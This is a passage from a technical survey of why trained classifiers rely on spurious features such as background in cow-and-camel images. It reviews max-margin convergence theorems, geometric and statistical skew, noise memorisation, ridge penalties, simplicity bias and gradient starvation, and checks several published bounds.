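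Copies of a training point can still slow convergence considerably. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, proved that with n training points and a constant step size, the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks like ln n/ln t, and that no better rate holds in general. Their worst case has one point at (0.1, 0) and n − 1 copies of a point at (0.2, 0.2). The max-margin direction is the first axis, and the copies don't affect it because their margin is larger. But when training starts from zero weights, the copies leave the weight vector with a component of at least ln(n/2) along the second axis, which is 6.2 for n = 1,000.

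The four-point dataset behaves similarly when only one of n points is a minority point. Then p = 1 − 1/n, and for B = 1 the spurious weight tends to ½ ln(n − 1), which is 3.45 for n = 1,000.

### The theorem for matched groups

Theorem 4 of Nagarajan and colleagues (stated informally as Theorem 2 in their main text) extends the four-point result to invariant features of any dimension. It assumes that the task meets their five constraints and that the classifier starts from zero and follows gradient flow on exponential loss. It also requires the invariant features to have exactly the same distribution in the majority and minority groups of the training set. For example, every cow that appears on grass must also appear on sand, in the same proportions.

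With a vector of invariant weights there is no single weight ratio, so the theorem compares the two contributions to the output. For large t and every training point,

ln((c + p)/(c + √(p(1 − p)))) / (2M · ln(1 + t)) ≤ B · w_sp / |w_inv · x_inv| ≤ ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln(1 + t)

Here M is the largest margin that the max-margin classifier gives to any training point, and c = 2(2M − 1)/B². The theorem omits constant factors, and the ones above come from its proof. The informal version also drops M and replaces c with 1.

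Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5. In the upper bound, the factor in front of 1/ln t rises from zero to infinity as p goes from 0.5 to 1, as Nagarajan and colleagues describe. Their description does not hold for the lower bound, where the logarithm never exceeds ln((c + 1)/c), which is 0.41 for c = 2.

### The proof

Because the groups match, the loss is a product. Let G be the average of exp(−y(w_inv · x_inv)) over the training points. Then

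L = G · (p · exp(−B · w_sp) + (1 − p) · exp(B · w_sp))

dw_sp/dt = B · G · (p · exp(−B · w_sp) − (1 − p) · exp(B · w_sp))

Matching also ensures that the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. Each set of invariant features occurs once with a helpful spurious feature and once with a misleading one. The spurious contributions cancel when the two margins are averaged, leaving only the invariant contribution. If both margins are at least 1, the invariant contribution is therefore at least 1, so setting w_sp to zero keeps every constraint satisfied and reduces the norm. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the invariant contribution on a training point then grows like m · ln t, with m between 1 and M, so for large enough t it lies between ½ ln(1 + t) and 2M · ln(1 + t).

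As on the four-point dataset, a spurious weight that starts from zero never crosses the balance point, so B · w_sp is at most half the log-odds. Dividing this limit by ½ ln(1 + t) gives the upper bound.

For the lower bound, the proof makes the growth of w_sp slower in two ways. It replaces exp(B · w_sp) in the second term by its ceiling, √(p/(1 − p)), and it replaces G by (1 + t)^(−2M), the value it would have if every point had the largest possible margin:

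dw_sp/dt ≥ B · (1 + t)^(−2M) · (p · exp(−B · w_sp) − √(p(1 − p)))

All the terms in w_sp can now go on one side and all the terms in t on the other. Integrating from 0 to t, the time side gives B/(2M − 1) times a factor that is at least ½ for large t. Rearranging leaves

B · w_sp ≥ ln((c + p)/(c + √(p(1 − p))))

and dividing by 2M · ln(1 + t) gives the lower bound.

### A gap in the proof

The proof establishes G ≥ (1 + t)^(−2M) only for large t, but integrates this bound from t = 0. With M = 1, half of the integral comes from t < 1, so the early part matters. On the four-point dataset with B = 1, the inequality holds from t = 0, so this gap does not affect the result there.

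The result can fail when the invariant feature is much larger than the spurious one. With a single invariant feature of size 10, B = 1 and p = 0.9, M is still 1 because the max-margin classifier uses a weight of 0.1. The inequality for G is then false until t exceeds about 90, and the resulting lower bound, with the proof's constants, stays false until about t = 3 million. At t = 1,000, for example, the exact ratio of the two contributions is 0.0078, while the bound is 0.0168.

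Adjusting the constants repairs the argument. G is positive at every finite time, so there is a constant k > 0, depending on the dataset, such that G ≥ k · (1 + t)^(−2M) for all t ≥ 0. The integration then works with c/k in place of c. The theorem still holds because it gives a rate only up to constants.

A different estimate gives a stronger result. Bao uses a lower bound on the exponential loss that holds from the start of training. If no training input is longer than R, the gradient is never longer than R · L. Under gradient flow L falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so 1/L grows at a rate of at most R². Starting from zero weights, this gives

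L ≥ 1/(1 + R²t)

The factor that multiplies G in the loss never exceeds 1 on the path from zero, so G is at least as large as L, and the integral of G over all time is infinite. If w_sp stopped short of its ceiling, the bracket in its flow equation would stay above some positive number and w_sp would have to grow without limit, which is a contradiction. So w_sp converges to the ceiling itself. For a training point to which the max-margin classifier gives margin m,

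B · w_sp / |w_inv · x_inv| ≈ ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2m · ln t)

for large t. This is the four-point formula with one extra factor, m. It also confirms the printed lower bound once t is large enough, because the logarithm in that bound is always smaller than the half log-odds.

### How loose the bounds are

The four-point dataset with B = 1 has M = 1 and c = 2, so we can compare the bounds with the exact ratio.

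| | Lower bound | Exact ratio | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.6, t = 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| p = 0.9, t = 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.171 | 0.318 |
| p = 0.9, t = 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.083 | 0.159 |
| p = 0.99, t = 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The upper bound is within about a factor of two of the true value. The lower bound is around a tenth of the true value, and a seventeenth at p = 0.99, so it gives little information about how much reliance remains when the correlation is strong.

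The lower bound gets much weaker when some photographs are easier than others. Suppose that half the animals in each group are in full view and half are partly hidden, with invariant features of size 3 and 1 respectively. Then M = 3 and c = 10. At p = 0.9 and t = 1,000,000, the spurious contribution is about 0.087 times the invariant contribution for the partly hidden animals and 0.029 times for the others, but the lower bound is only 0.0007. The bound is this loose because the smallest margins dominate G, which is an average of exp(−margin). G actually falls like 1/t, but the proof uses a lower bound on G that falls like 1/t⁶.

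The upper bound is weak in a different way because it does not contain B. With B = 0.1, p = 0.9 and an invariant feature of size 1, the true ratio at t = 1,000 is about 0.008, but the bound is 0.318.

### How restrictive the matching condition is

The condition is very restrictive for real data. The third of the five constraints, that shape and ground are independent given the label, makes the two groups match in an infinite population. But the theorem requires them to match in the training sample, and no two natural photographs show exactly the same animal. Building a matched dataset with p = 0.9 would require pasting each animal onto its usual ground nine times and onto the other ground once. Nagarajan and colleagues do something similar in their experiments on statistical skew, copying images until the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one.

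The ratio can go to zero even if the groups don't fully match. Since ŵ is a combination of support vectors, its spurious weight is B times the difference between the majority's total coefficient and the minority's. If those totals are equal, the ratio goes to zero, no matter how much the easier photographs differ between the groups. But an ordinary sample gives no reason to expect them to be equal, since the larger group is more likely to contain the hardest animals. If the totals differ at all, the spurious weight keeps growing in proportion to ln t.

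## When does the classifier keep relying on the spurious feature however long it trains?

The classifier keeps relying on the spurious feature whenever the max-margin classifier gives that feature nonzero weight. Training moves the weights towards the max-margin direction, so longer training brings w_sp/w_inv closer to the max-margin classifier's ratio. This can happen even when the invariant feature alone classifies every training point correctly, because the max-margin classifier has the smallest norm among those that give every training point a margin of at least 1, and using the spurious feature can reduce the norm needed.

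Relying on the spurious feature can reduce the weight norm needed to classify every training point with a given margin if the minority group is easy to separate, if several spurious features together fit the whole sample, or if noise distinguishes individual minority points.

### A minority that is easier to separate

Suppose that some animals stand in full view and others are mostly hidden, with invariant features of size 4 and 1. Both kinds occur on both grounds in general, but the training sample happens to contain no hidden animals on the unusual ground. If the spurious feature has size B = 3, two constraints decide the max-margin classifier:

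w_inv + 3w_sp ≥ 1 (hidden animals on the usual ground)

4w_inv − 3w_sp ≥ 1 (animals in full view on the unusual ground)

Without the spurious feature, the classifier needs w_inv = 1, which has a norm of 1. The least-norm solution is w_inv = 0.4 and w_sp = 0.2, which has a norm of 0.45. The weight ratio therefore tends to 0.5 instead of zero. A hidden cow on sand gets a margin proportional to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it is misclassified, and further training does not correct it.

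More generally, suppose the animals in full view have size r. The spurious contribution then tends to (r − 1)/2 times the contribution of a hidden animal's shape, or B² times if that is smaller. If B > 1 and r > 3, hidden animals on a misleading ground stay misclassified.

The agreement rate p matters here only because it sets the size of the minority. In a set of 1,000 photographs where 5% of the animals are hidden, the minority has about ten photographs at p = 0.99, and there is a 60% chance that none of them shows a hidden animal. At p = 0.9, the minority has about 100 photographs, and the chance falls to 0.6%.

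This is a small case of the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues describe. Their general argument compares two norms for classifiers that use only invariant features. V_all is the smallest norm that can give every training point a margin of at least 1, and V_min is the smallest norm that can do this for the minority alone. Adding points never lowers the required norm, because each point adds a constraint. They found that the norm keeps growing with the number of points for random features of handwritten digits and of CIFAR-10 photographs (a standard set of small images in ten classes). They do not explain the growth, but suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. When the norm grows this way, V_min is well below V_all because the minority is small.

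A classifier can exploit this gap by setting w_sp = 1/B and adding twice the minority's own classifier. The spurious feature then gives every majority point a margin of 1. It costs every minority point 1, but the doubled classifier gives that point 2. The squared norm is

1/B² + 4V_min²

and if this is less than V_all², ignoring the spurious feature can't be the cheapest solution. (The minority's classifier must also put no majority point on the wrong side. Nagarajan and colleagues build this requirement into their theorem and found that it barely changes the norm.)

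The same comparison bounds the spurious weight. If the spurious feature contributes B · w_sp to a majority point, the invariant features must still supply the remaining 1 − B · w_sp, which costs a norm of at least (1 − B · w_sp) · V_all. The whole classifier costs no more than the one just constructed, so

B · w_sp ≥ 1 − √(1/B² + 4V_min²) / V_all

For the upper bound, the invariant features must give every minority point a margin of 1 + B · w_sp to make up for the misleading ground. That costs at least (1 + B · w_sp) · V_min, and the total cannot exceed V_all, so

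B · w_sp ≤ V_all/V_min − 1

In the example with hidden animals, V_all is 1 and V_min is 0.25. The bounds are 0.40 and 3, and the true value is 0.6.

The published statements differ slightly from this. Theorem 3, the full version, has a weaker lower bound than its own proof supports, because it leaves the ratio of the two norms unsquared. Theorem 1, the informal version for B = 1, reads

1 − 2√(V_min/V_all) ≤ w_sp ≤ V_all/V_min − 1

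and drops the 1/B² term, without which the lower bound can fail. If the animals have sizes 1 and 100 and B = 1, it promises a spurious weight of at least 0.8, but the max-margin classifier has w_sp = 0.5. The term is negligible when B · V_all is large, which is the case they have in mind.

A spurious contribution near 1 can cause misclassification when the ground changes. Reversing the ground under a majority point lowers its margin by 2B · w_sp, so a point with a margin of 1 is misclassified once B · w_sp exceeds ½. As p approaches 1, the minority shrinks, V_min/V_all falls towards zero, and the lower bound rises towards 1. As p approaches 0.5, the two norms become similar and the upper bound falls towards zero.

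Their digit experiment fits this pattern. They multiplied each image by a random matrix and set negative results to zero, which gave each image 50,000 features, in datasets of up to 6,400 images. They then appended colour as a feature with value ±100, about a tenth of the length of the feature vector. They tested the max-margin classifier itself, so slow convergence cannot explain why its accuracy on reversed colours fell as the training correlation rose. They saw a similar fall with two classes of CIFAR-10.

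### Several spurious features that fit the sample

Suppose there are fifteen independent spurious features, each of which matches the label 90% of the time. If the loss averages over the whole distribution, every weight ratio goes to zero as training continues. The limit is usually positive when the loss averages over a sample of 1,000 points instead.

A simple rule shows why. Suppose that the invariant feature always equals the label, so it adds the same amount, w_inv, to every margin. Let m* be the largest margin that the other features can guarantee on every training point when their weights have a combined length of 1. If the other weights have length v, the smallest margin is w_inv + v · m*. The cheapest way to bring this up to 1 is to choose

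v / w_inv = m*

provided that m* is positive. If it is not, any weight on the other features is wasted and v = 0. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the spurious features exactly when they could separate the training set without the invariant feature.

With fifteen spurious features at p = 0.9, a majority of them are wrong at the same time on only about 3 points in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 points has a 97% chance of containing no such point, and a majority vote of the spurious features then gets every label right. In a typical sample, the worst point has six features wrong and nine right. Equal weights give it a margin of 3/√15, so m* is at least 0.77, and the norm of the spurious weights stays at least 0.77 times the invariant weight.

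If the fifteen spurious weights are exactly equal, each is 0.2 times the invariant weight, so together they are three times the invariant weight. The classifier then misclassifies a cow for which all fifteen features mislead, however long it trains, whereas a classifier trained on the whole distribution gets that cow right by about t = 3 × 10^10. The difference appears only late in training, because on the whole distribution each spurious weight is still 0.18 times the invariant weight at t = 1,000,000.

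With a much larger sample, the limit is zero again. Among a million points, there is about a 90% chance, by my count of the combinations, that two have spurious features that are exact opposites relative to their labels. For example, one point might have eight of the features wrong and the other only the remaining seven. For any spurious weights, the contributions to these two margins add up to zero, so they can't both be positive. The max-margin classifier therefore gives zero weight to all fifteen spurious features.

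Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version in an appendix. If every spurious feature is right with probability above ½ + c/2, and there are enough features D for the number of training points n, then with probability at least 1 − δ

‖w_sp‖ / w_inv ≥ c√D / 2

where ‖w_sp‖ is the combined length of the spurious weights. Their printed condition on D, which is D ≥ √(2 ln(n/δ)) / (2c), is too weak. For p = 0.9, 1,000 points and δ = 0.05, it allows D = 3. But with three features the sample has a 63% chance of including a point on which all three are wrong. That point is the opposite of the many points on which all three are right, so the true limit is zero.

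The concentration inequality in their proof requires D ≥ 8 ln(n/δ)/c², or about 124 features here. The example has only 15, so its positive limit follows from the direct count rather than from the inequality.

### Noise that identifies the minority

Real inputs also contain details unrelated to the label, such as the exact arrangement of clouds. A classifier with enough of these details can memorise each minority photograph and use the ground to classify the rest.

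Puli and colleagues represent such details by adding d − 2 coordinates of standard Gaussian noise to each input in the four-point dataset, for d in total. They trained a linear classifier with logistic loss on 1,000 points (p = 0.9, B = 10, d = 300) and tested it on data with an agreement rate of 0.1.

After 50,000 passes through the data, training loss was around 10^−9 and training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy was below 40%. The classifier was right on about 90% of the test points where the spurious feature agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it did not. It had fitted the minority training points using their noise, which did not help it classify new minority points.

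Memorising is cheap when d is large. Independent noise vectors then have a length of about √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. Set w_sp = 1/B, so that majority points have a margin of 1 and minority points have −1. Each minority point needs another 2. Adding its own noise vector, multiplied by its label and by 2/d, supplies this and hardly affects the other points. It costs 4/d in squared norm, so for k minority points the total is about

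4k/d + 1/B²

Using only the invariant feature costs 1. With 100 minority points, 10,000 noise coordinates and B = 10, memorising costs 0.05.

Theorem 1 makes this precise. It says that constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ exist such that, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the max-margin classifier has B · w_sp > w_inv if

- n is above N₀ and the minority has fewer than n/10 points,
- d ≥ C₁ · k · ln(3n), and
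- B > C₂ · √(d/k).

The proof shows that any classifier relying at least as much on the invariant feature as on the spurious one has a squared norm of at least about 10k/d when d is large, compared with 4k/d + 1/B² for the memorising classifier. This lower bound uses ten points for every minority point, so there can be at most n/10 minority points. The condition on d keeps the noise vectors nearly orthogonal. The condition on B keeps 1/B² below about 2.1k/d, so the memorising classifier has the smaller norm.

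When B · w_sp exceeds w_inv, accuracy on new minority points is at most 50%. Their margins are centred on w_inv − B · w_sp, which is negative, and the noise is equally likely to raise or lower them.

The theorem does not cover the 300-dimensional run. Working through the proof gives C₂ ≈ 0.69 and C₁ ≈ 5.6 million, so with 100 minority points among 1,000, the theorem requires more than four billion dimensions. The constants in such proofs are often far from the best possible, so this requirement alone is only weak evidence about whether the max-margin classifier fails at d = 300.

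The rule for m* allows a better estimate. The other features are now the spurious feature and the noise. A standard formula for large Gaussian samples gives m* as the largest m for which some number s satisfies

p · E[(m − s + g)₊²] + (1 − p) · E[(m + s + g)₊²] ≤ d/n

Here g is a standard Gaussian variable, s is the spurious contribution, and (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. This neglects the size of the spurious weight itself, which is small for B = 10. For d = 300, n = 1,000 and p = 0.9, I get m* ≈ 0.1. The max-margin classifier would then have an invariant weight about ten times the combined length of all its other weights, and it would classify almost every test point correctly.

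If this estimate is right, the failure after 50,000 passes is not a property of the max-margin classifier, and more likely comes from slow convergence or an optimiser that converges to a different classifier. The formula still supports the broader claim, because the spurious contribution exceeds the invariant one once d passes about 750. Below about d = 260, the noise and the spurious feature can no longer separate the training set by themselves, and the spurious contribution is zero in the limit. In another of Puli and colleagues' runs, with d = 200, the classifier still had some spurious weight but reached 100% test accuracy.

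To isolate the effect of noise, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, trained the same kind of model with and without noise coordinates, using an agreement rate of 0.9 and a spurious feature scaled up by a factor of 5. Both models learned the spurious feature first. Without noise, the classifier could fit the minority only by using the invariant feature, and it ended up accurate on new minority points. With noise, it memorised the minority instead and kept relying on the spurious feature, because fitting the training data no longer required a change.

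The theorem covers a linear classifier with a weight penalty that shrinks slowly to zero as the sample grows. With noise, the classifier gets every training point right but predicts the spurious attribute on new points, even if the agreement rate is only slightly above a half. The stated conditions are that the spurious feature is large enough and that d is much larger than ln n.

The condition on d is not sufficient. When a linear classifier has far fewer weights than training points, its error on new points from the training distribution is close to its training error. A classifier that classified new photographs by the ground would get every minority photograph wrong, so it would also make errors in training. For a classifier to fit the training set perfectly and still classify new photographs by the ground, the number of noise coordinates must grow at least roughly in proportion to n.

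### Is overparameterisation necessary?

A model is *overparameterised* when it has more weights than training points. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues showed in 2020 that overparameterisation can make reliance on spurious features worse when training gives extra weight to the minority. But the invariant feature in their setup is noisy, so their result does not cover the case where it predicts the label perfectly.

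Puli and colleagues argue that reliance on the spurious feature does not require overparameterisation, and they count Nagarajan and colleagues among those who name it as a cause. That description of Nagarajan and colleagues is only partly fair. The digit experiment did use overparameterised models, with 50,000 features for at most 6,400 images. But the theorem on geometric skew assumes nothing about the number of weights, and Nagarajan and colleagues describe their results as agnostic about overparameterisation. In the example with hidden animals, the classifier has two weights and permanently fails on some photographs, however many there are.

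A stronger objection from Puli and colleagues is that a positive spurious weight does not by itself imply poor accuracy. In the same example with r = 2, the spurious contribution tends to half that of a hidden animal's shape, and reversing the ground causes no errors. Their own theorem does imply errors because it compares the two contributions directly.

A corollary of Theorem 1 proves that the classifier can keep relying on the spurious feature however long it trains, even with fewer weights than training points, but it covers only extreme cases. With C₁ at 5.6 million, the corollary allows even one minority point only if there are more than 100 million training points. The Gaussian estimate is more informative. For 1,000 points and p = 0.9, it predicts that the reliance persists from about 750 dimensions upwards, so overparameterisation isn't necessary, but the classifier still needs nearly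 as many dimensions as points. Extra dimensions favour the spurious feature because they make individual points easier to memorise.

### Regression and the effect of a penalty

Wide models trained with squared loss can also keep relying on a spurious feature, even though squared loss has no max-margin limit. Bombari and Mondelli study linear regression in which the label depends only on the core features and noise, and the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. They measure reliance by replacing the core part of an input with an unrelated one and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the spurious part.

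For ordinary least squares with more data points than inputs, they prove that the covariance is zero on average over the label noise. Adding a *ridge penalty*, λ times the squared norm of the weights, makes it positive in general. The four-point dataset with B = 1 and unlimited data shows how. Write α = 2p − 1 for the correlation between the two features. The penalised weights then have the ratio

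w_sp/w_inv = αλ / (1 + λ − α²)

At p = 0.9, the ratio is 0 without a penalty and 0.5 at λ = 0.6, and it approaches 0.8 as λ grows. This upper limit is 2p − 1, which is also the ratio at the start of gradient flow, so a very strong penalty has the same effect on the ratio as very short training.

Bombari and Mondelli's measure behaves differently under a strong penalty. On the four points it equals

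α²λ / ((1 + λ)² − α²)

which peaks at 0.2 when λ = 0.6 and then falls, although the weight ratio keeps rising. It falls because the penalty shrinks the whole output. They also prove that, given enough data and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest test loss on ordinary data lies in the range where the measure is still increasing. Tuning λ on such data therefore selects a model that relies on the spurious features to some extent.

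Puli and colleagues saw a related effect with logistic loss. In a run with 800 dimensions, a penalty of 10^−8 raised test accuracy to about 50%, but larger penalties lowered it below its value with no penalty. Their explanation is that with B = 10, weights of a given norm reduce the loss more when they rely on the spurious feature and the noise.

Overparameterisation can act as a hidden penalty. Bombari and Mondelli consider a *random features* model, which passes the inputs through a fixed random layer and trains only the weights after it. When this layer is much wider than the number of training points n, they prove that the model's predictions approach those of ridge regression on the original inputs. This holds even if training uses no penalty and continues until the model fits the data exactly. For a model with 2d inputs, the effective penalty is then

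λ = (2d/n) · (nonlinear part / linear part)

where the fraction compares the squared sizes of the nonlinear and linear parts of the function that the random layer applies.

An experiment with d = 400 and n = 2,000 tested this. The common function tanh gives an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the unpenalised model relied measurably on the spurious features. A nearly linear function gives an effective penalty of about 0.005, and the reliance almost disappeared, even though that model was also overparameterised.

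## Do neural networks behave the same way?

Neural networks behave only partly like the linear classifier. They also pick up a spurious feature early in training, and the gradient on the invariant feature then weakens. But in neural networks the spurious share is not guaranteed to fade, however long training goes on. Whether a network comes to use the invariant feature depends on how complicated each feature is, how much data there is, and the network's activation function (the nonlinear step between layers).

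### Copying the majority group

Ordinary image datasets can contain both skews, so Nagarajan and colleagues built datasets that contain only the statistical one. They took images without a spurious feature and made several versions of each, adding a spurious feature that agreed with the label in some and disagreed in others. In this control set, the majority and minority contain the same underlying images. They then duplicated majority images until the majority outnumbered the minority by about ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry, so any extra reliance on the spurious feature must come from the imbalance.

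In the first task, a fully connected network sorted handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The spurious feature was a second image channel with every pixel off or every pixel on. The control set had 60,000 images, made from 30,000 digits, and the skewed set had 330,000. In the second task, a ResNet (a common type of convolutional network) sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and the spurious feature was a pattern of coloured lines, with one pattern for each class. Ten versions of 5,000 photographs gave a control set of 50,000, and the skewed set had 455,000. (These sizes make the second ratio 9.1 to 1. A footnote that arrives at 10 to 1 miscounts the matching images.)

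At test time, they varied the strength of the spurious feature and made it either agree or disagree with every label. In both tasks, the network trained on the skewed set was less robust to these changes. One sentence in the appendix states the opposite for CIFAR-10, apparently by mistake.

If both networks made the same number of passes through their data, the one trained on skewed data took 5.5 times as many gradient steps on the digits and 9.1 times as many on the photographs. In the linear theory, extra steps reduce reliance on the spurious feature, so the comparison may understate the effect of the imbalance. But the experiment compares the networks only at the end of training, so it doesn't test whether the reliance fades or how fast.

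The CIFAR-10 control network also lost some accuracy when the lines changed, although its training set had neither skew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect this drop has other causes, specific to how networks learn.

Geometric skew seems to affect networks too. In another experiment, a ResNet learned to tell cats from dogs in 18,000 photographs, about 20 of them tinted green and the rest blue. The tint was unrelated to the label, yet accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test photograph was green. Nagarajan and colleagues explain this by the difference between the two colour channels, which reproduces the picture in a blue photograph and its negative in a green one. A network that uses this difference therefore classifies nearly all the training photographs correctly and can fit the green ones separately. Accuracy fell less when a tenth of the training photographs were green.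 The explanation is informal, but it shows that a spurious feature need not be something a person would notice in the picture.

### When one feature is simpler than the other

The two features of the four-point dataset are equally simple, which is rarely true of features in real images. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to use simple features first, or exclusively. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that the decision boundary needs.

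One of the datasets built by Shah and colleagues has 50 coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly. On the first, the two classes lie on either side of zero, so one straight boundary is enough. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces. To find out which coordinates a network used, they shuffled the values of some coordinates between examples. Shuffling the first coordinate reduced the network to chance, while shuffling the other 49 left its outputs essentially unchanged. Similarly, networks trained on images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck used only the digit.

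Given two perfect features, a linear classifier keeps weight on both, but these networks used only one.

In a second version of the 50-coordinate dataset, the first coordinate was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a classifier using it alone could be right at most 95% of the time. The other 49 coordinates were still perfectly predictive. The networks relied on the first coordinate anyway, which lowered their accuracy even on new data of the same kind. This is the clearest departure from the linear account, in which a feature that is always right eventually outweighs one that is right 95% of the time. However, Shah and colleagues trained for a finite time, so the networks might have changed with much longer training.

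### Gradient starvation

*Gradient starvation* is a proposed explanation for simplicity bias in the features a network uses. When a network learns one feature quickly, the examples that contain it soon have large margins and contribute little to the gradient, leaving little gradient for learning other features. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it refers to frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones.

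*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an example with two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. When the crescents overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When a small shift makes the crescents separable by a straight line with a gap of only 0.1, the same network learns a nearly straight boundary that runs very close to the points and ignores the vertical coordinate. Longer training does not restore the curve, and neither does weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation or a different optimiser.

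The paper also gives a formal definition. It treats a wide network as linear in its parameters, an approximation that holds when the parameters barely move during training. The features are then fixed directions with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, and z₁ and z₂ are the network's responses to the first two at the end of training with a weight penalty. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

or in words, if making feature 1 stronger reduces the final response to feature 2. Theorem 2 proves that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the same examples contain a little of both.

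The theorem treats the network as linear in its parameters, so starvation does not require nonlinearity, and a version of it occurs in the cow-and-camel classifier. If shape and ground always agree, and a penalty of 0.005 times the squared norm of the weights is added to the exponential loss, the invariant weight ends at 1.96 when B = 1 but only 0.52 when B = 3, because the larger spurious feature has already removed most of the loss.

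Training on the original four-point dataset uses no weight penalty, and the minority group keeps supplying gradient for the invariant weight, so starvation only delays the learning of that weight. In the crescents example, the horizontal coordinate predicts the label of every training point, so the network can reduce its loss almost to zero without learning the vertical coordinate.

### Early training is nearly linear

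Theory for nonlinear networks agrees most closely with the linear account at the start of training. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, build on an earlier proof that a wide two-layer network at first behaves like a linear model of its inputs. They show that the contribution of each feature to the output then grows in proportion to

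- the share of the data in the class times the squared size of the feature, for an invariant feature, and
- the share of the data in which the feature occurs with that class, minus the share in which it occurs with the other class, times the squared size, for a spurious feature.

For a dataset like the four points, with balanced classes, the first quantity is ½ and the second is ½(2p − 1)B². The spurious contribution is larger when B²(2p − 1) > 1, which is the same condition under which the linear classifier misclassifies the minority at first.

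The network's output therefore soon separates the majority from the minority, because the spurious feature raises the majority's margins and lowers the minority's. Yang and colleagues prove this for nearly all the training examples, if the majority is large enough relative to the noise. They also trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on coloured digits and found that colour almost entirely determined the output during the first two passes through the data.

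The second theorem concerns a slightly later time and includes noise. Let R_sp and R_inv be the noise of the spurious and invariant features, each divided by the feature's size. If the minority makes up a vanishing share of the data, the invariant feature's contribution on majority examples is at most about √2 · R_sp/R_inv, so a spurious feature with much less noise for its size than the invariant one dominates the output. The theorem uses squared loss, under which a linear classifier's reliance on the spurious feature in the four-point data decays at the rate 2(1 − p). That rate goes to zero as the minority vanishes, so the theorem doesn't show that the dominance would last if the minority were a fixed share of the data.

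*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) connects shortcuts with the neural tangent kernel, which Fazla and Hashemi also use. In the regime this kernel describes, a network learns the kernel's top eigenfunctions fastest. The paper measures the "availability" of a shortcut to the network and finds that it rises with the correlation between shortcut and label. The four points with B = 1 show the same pattern, since their top eigenvalue is 2p. However, in an experiment on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the measure did not detect the one that the network learned later.

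*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) also separates a feature's availability, roughly how easily a network can extract it from the input, from how well it predicts the label. The paper varies the two independently and finds that networks sometimes rely on a feature that is more available but predicts less well. Its theory indicates that a bias towards shortcuts is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero), but not in a linear network. The claim about linear networks can hold only in the limit of long training, because a linear classifier stopped early does favour a large spurious feature. With that qualification, it agrees with the four-point result, where the weight ratio tends to zero for every B.

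### The invariant feature arrives late

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained two-layer networks on inputs of +1s and −1s, which let them set each feature's complexity exactly. In one family of tasks, each feature was a *parity*, the product of a fixed set of inputs, which is much harder to learn when the set is larger. In a typical run, the spurious feature was the product of 4 inputs, the invariant feature was the product of 10 others, and the two agreed 90% of the time.

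Their formulas for the first gradient imply that the spurious signal in such a task starts out roughly (2p − 1) · n^((c−s)/2) times as large as the invariant one, where n is the number of inputs, and c and s are the numbers of inputs in the invariant and spurious products. The factor 2p − 1 is the same as in the linear classifier. The factor n^((c−s)/2) comes from the difference in complexity, and it equals n³ when the invariant product has 10 inputs and the spurious one has 4.

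Once the network has learned the spurious feature, its output is the full log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), with the sign of that feature. Most majority examples then contribute little to the gradient. Qiu and colleagues show that the gradient on the invariant feature falls to 4p(1 − p) times what it would be without the spurious feature. That factor is 0.96 at p = 0.6, 0.36 at p = 0.9 and 0.04 at p = 0.99. This may help explain their observation that the correlation had little effect on the learning time up to a threshold and a large effect beyond it.

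The gradient shrinks but doesn't vanish, and the networks in these experiments eventually learned the invariant feature. They learned the two features in largely separate groups of hidden units. When the correlation was strong, the group for the spurious feature kept its weights after the other group had overtaken it.

To explain this, Qiu and colleagues write the output as γ_c times the invariant feature plus γ_s times the spurious one. The average loss is exactly the logistic loss on the four points with B = 1, with γ_c and γ_s in place of w_inv and w_sp. As γ_c goes to infinity, the best γ_s falls to the half log-odds, as in the linear classifier, and only its share of the output goes to zero. Qiu and colleagues remark instead that the best γ_s itself goes to zero, and that only the limited length of training prevents this. Correcting this strengthens their conclusion, since even unlimited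 training would leave the spurious part of such a network in place.

In a second family of tasks, the networks learned both features at once. Each feature in these tasks is a *staircase*, a sum of products in which each term has one more input than the last. Learning the short products therefore helps with learning the long ones. The networks worked up from the short products in each feature and had no early stage of relying on the spurious feature alone.

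### A shortcut before an XOR rule

Qiu and colleagues had to assume that the network had already learned the spurious feature, and they analysed training from that point. In June 2026, LaBonte and Muthukumar removed that assumption for the dataset in which the label depends on whether two inputs differ (the XOR rule) and a third input usually agrees with the label. Their proof follows a two-layer network from its random start through three phases of training, under stochastic gradient descent with fresh data at every step.

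1. In a very short first phase, the output weight of each hidden unit comes to have the same sign as the unit's weight on the spurious input.
2. The spurious weights then grow geometrically, because the gradient on each layer is proportional to the weights in the other. The XOR weights can also grow geometrically at this stage, but their head start is smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction is simply the sign of the spurious input on almost every example.
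3. For the rest of training, the majority margins are large, and the growth of the spurious weights slows. The gradient on the XOR weights now shrinks exponentially as those margins grow, so these weights hardly move.

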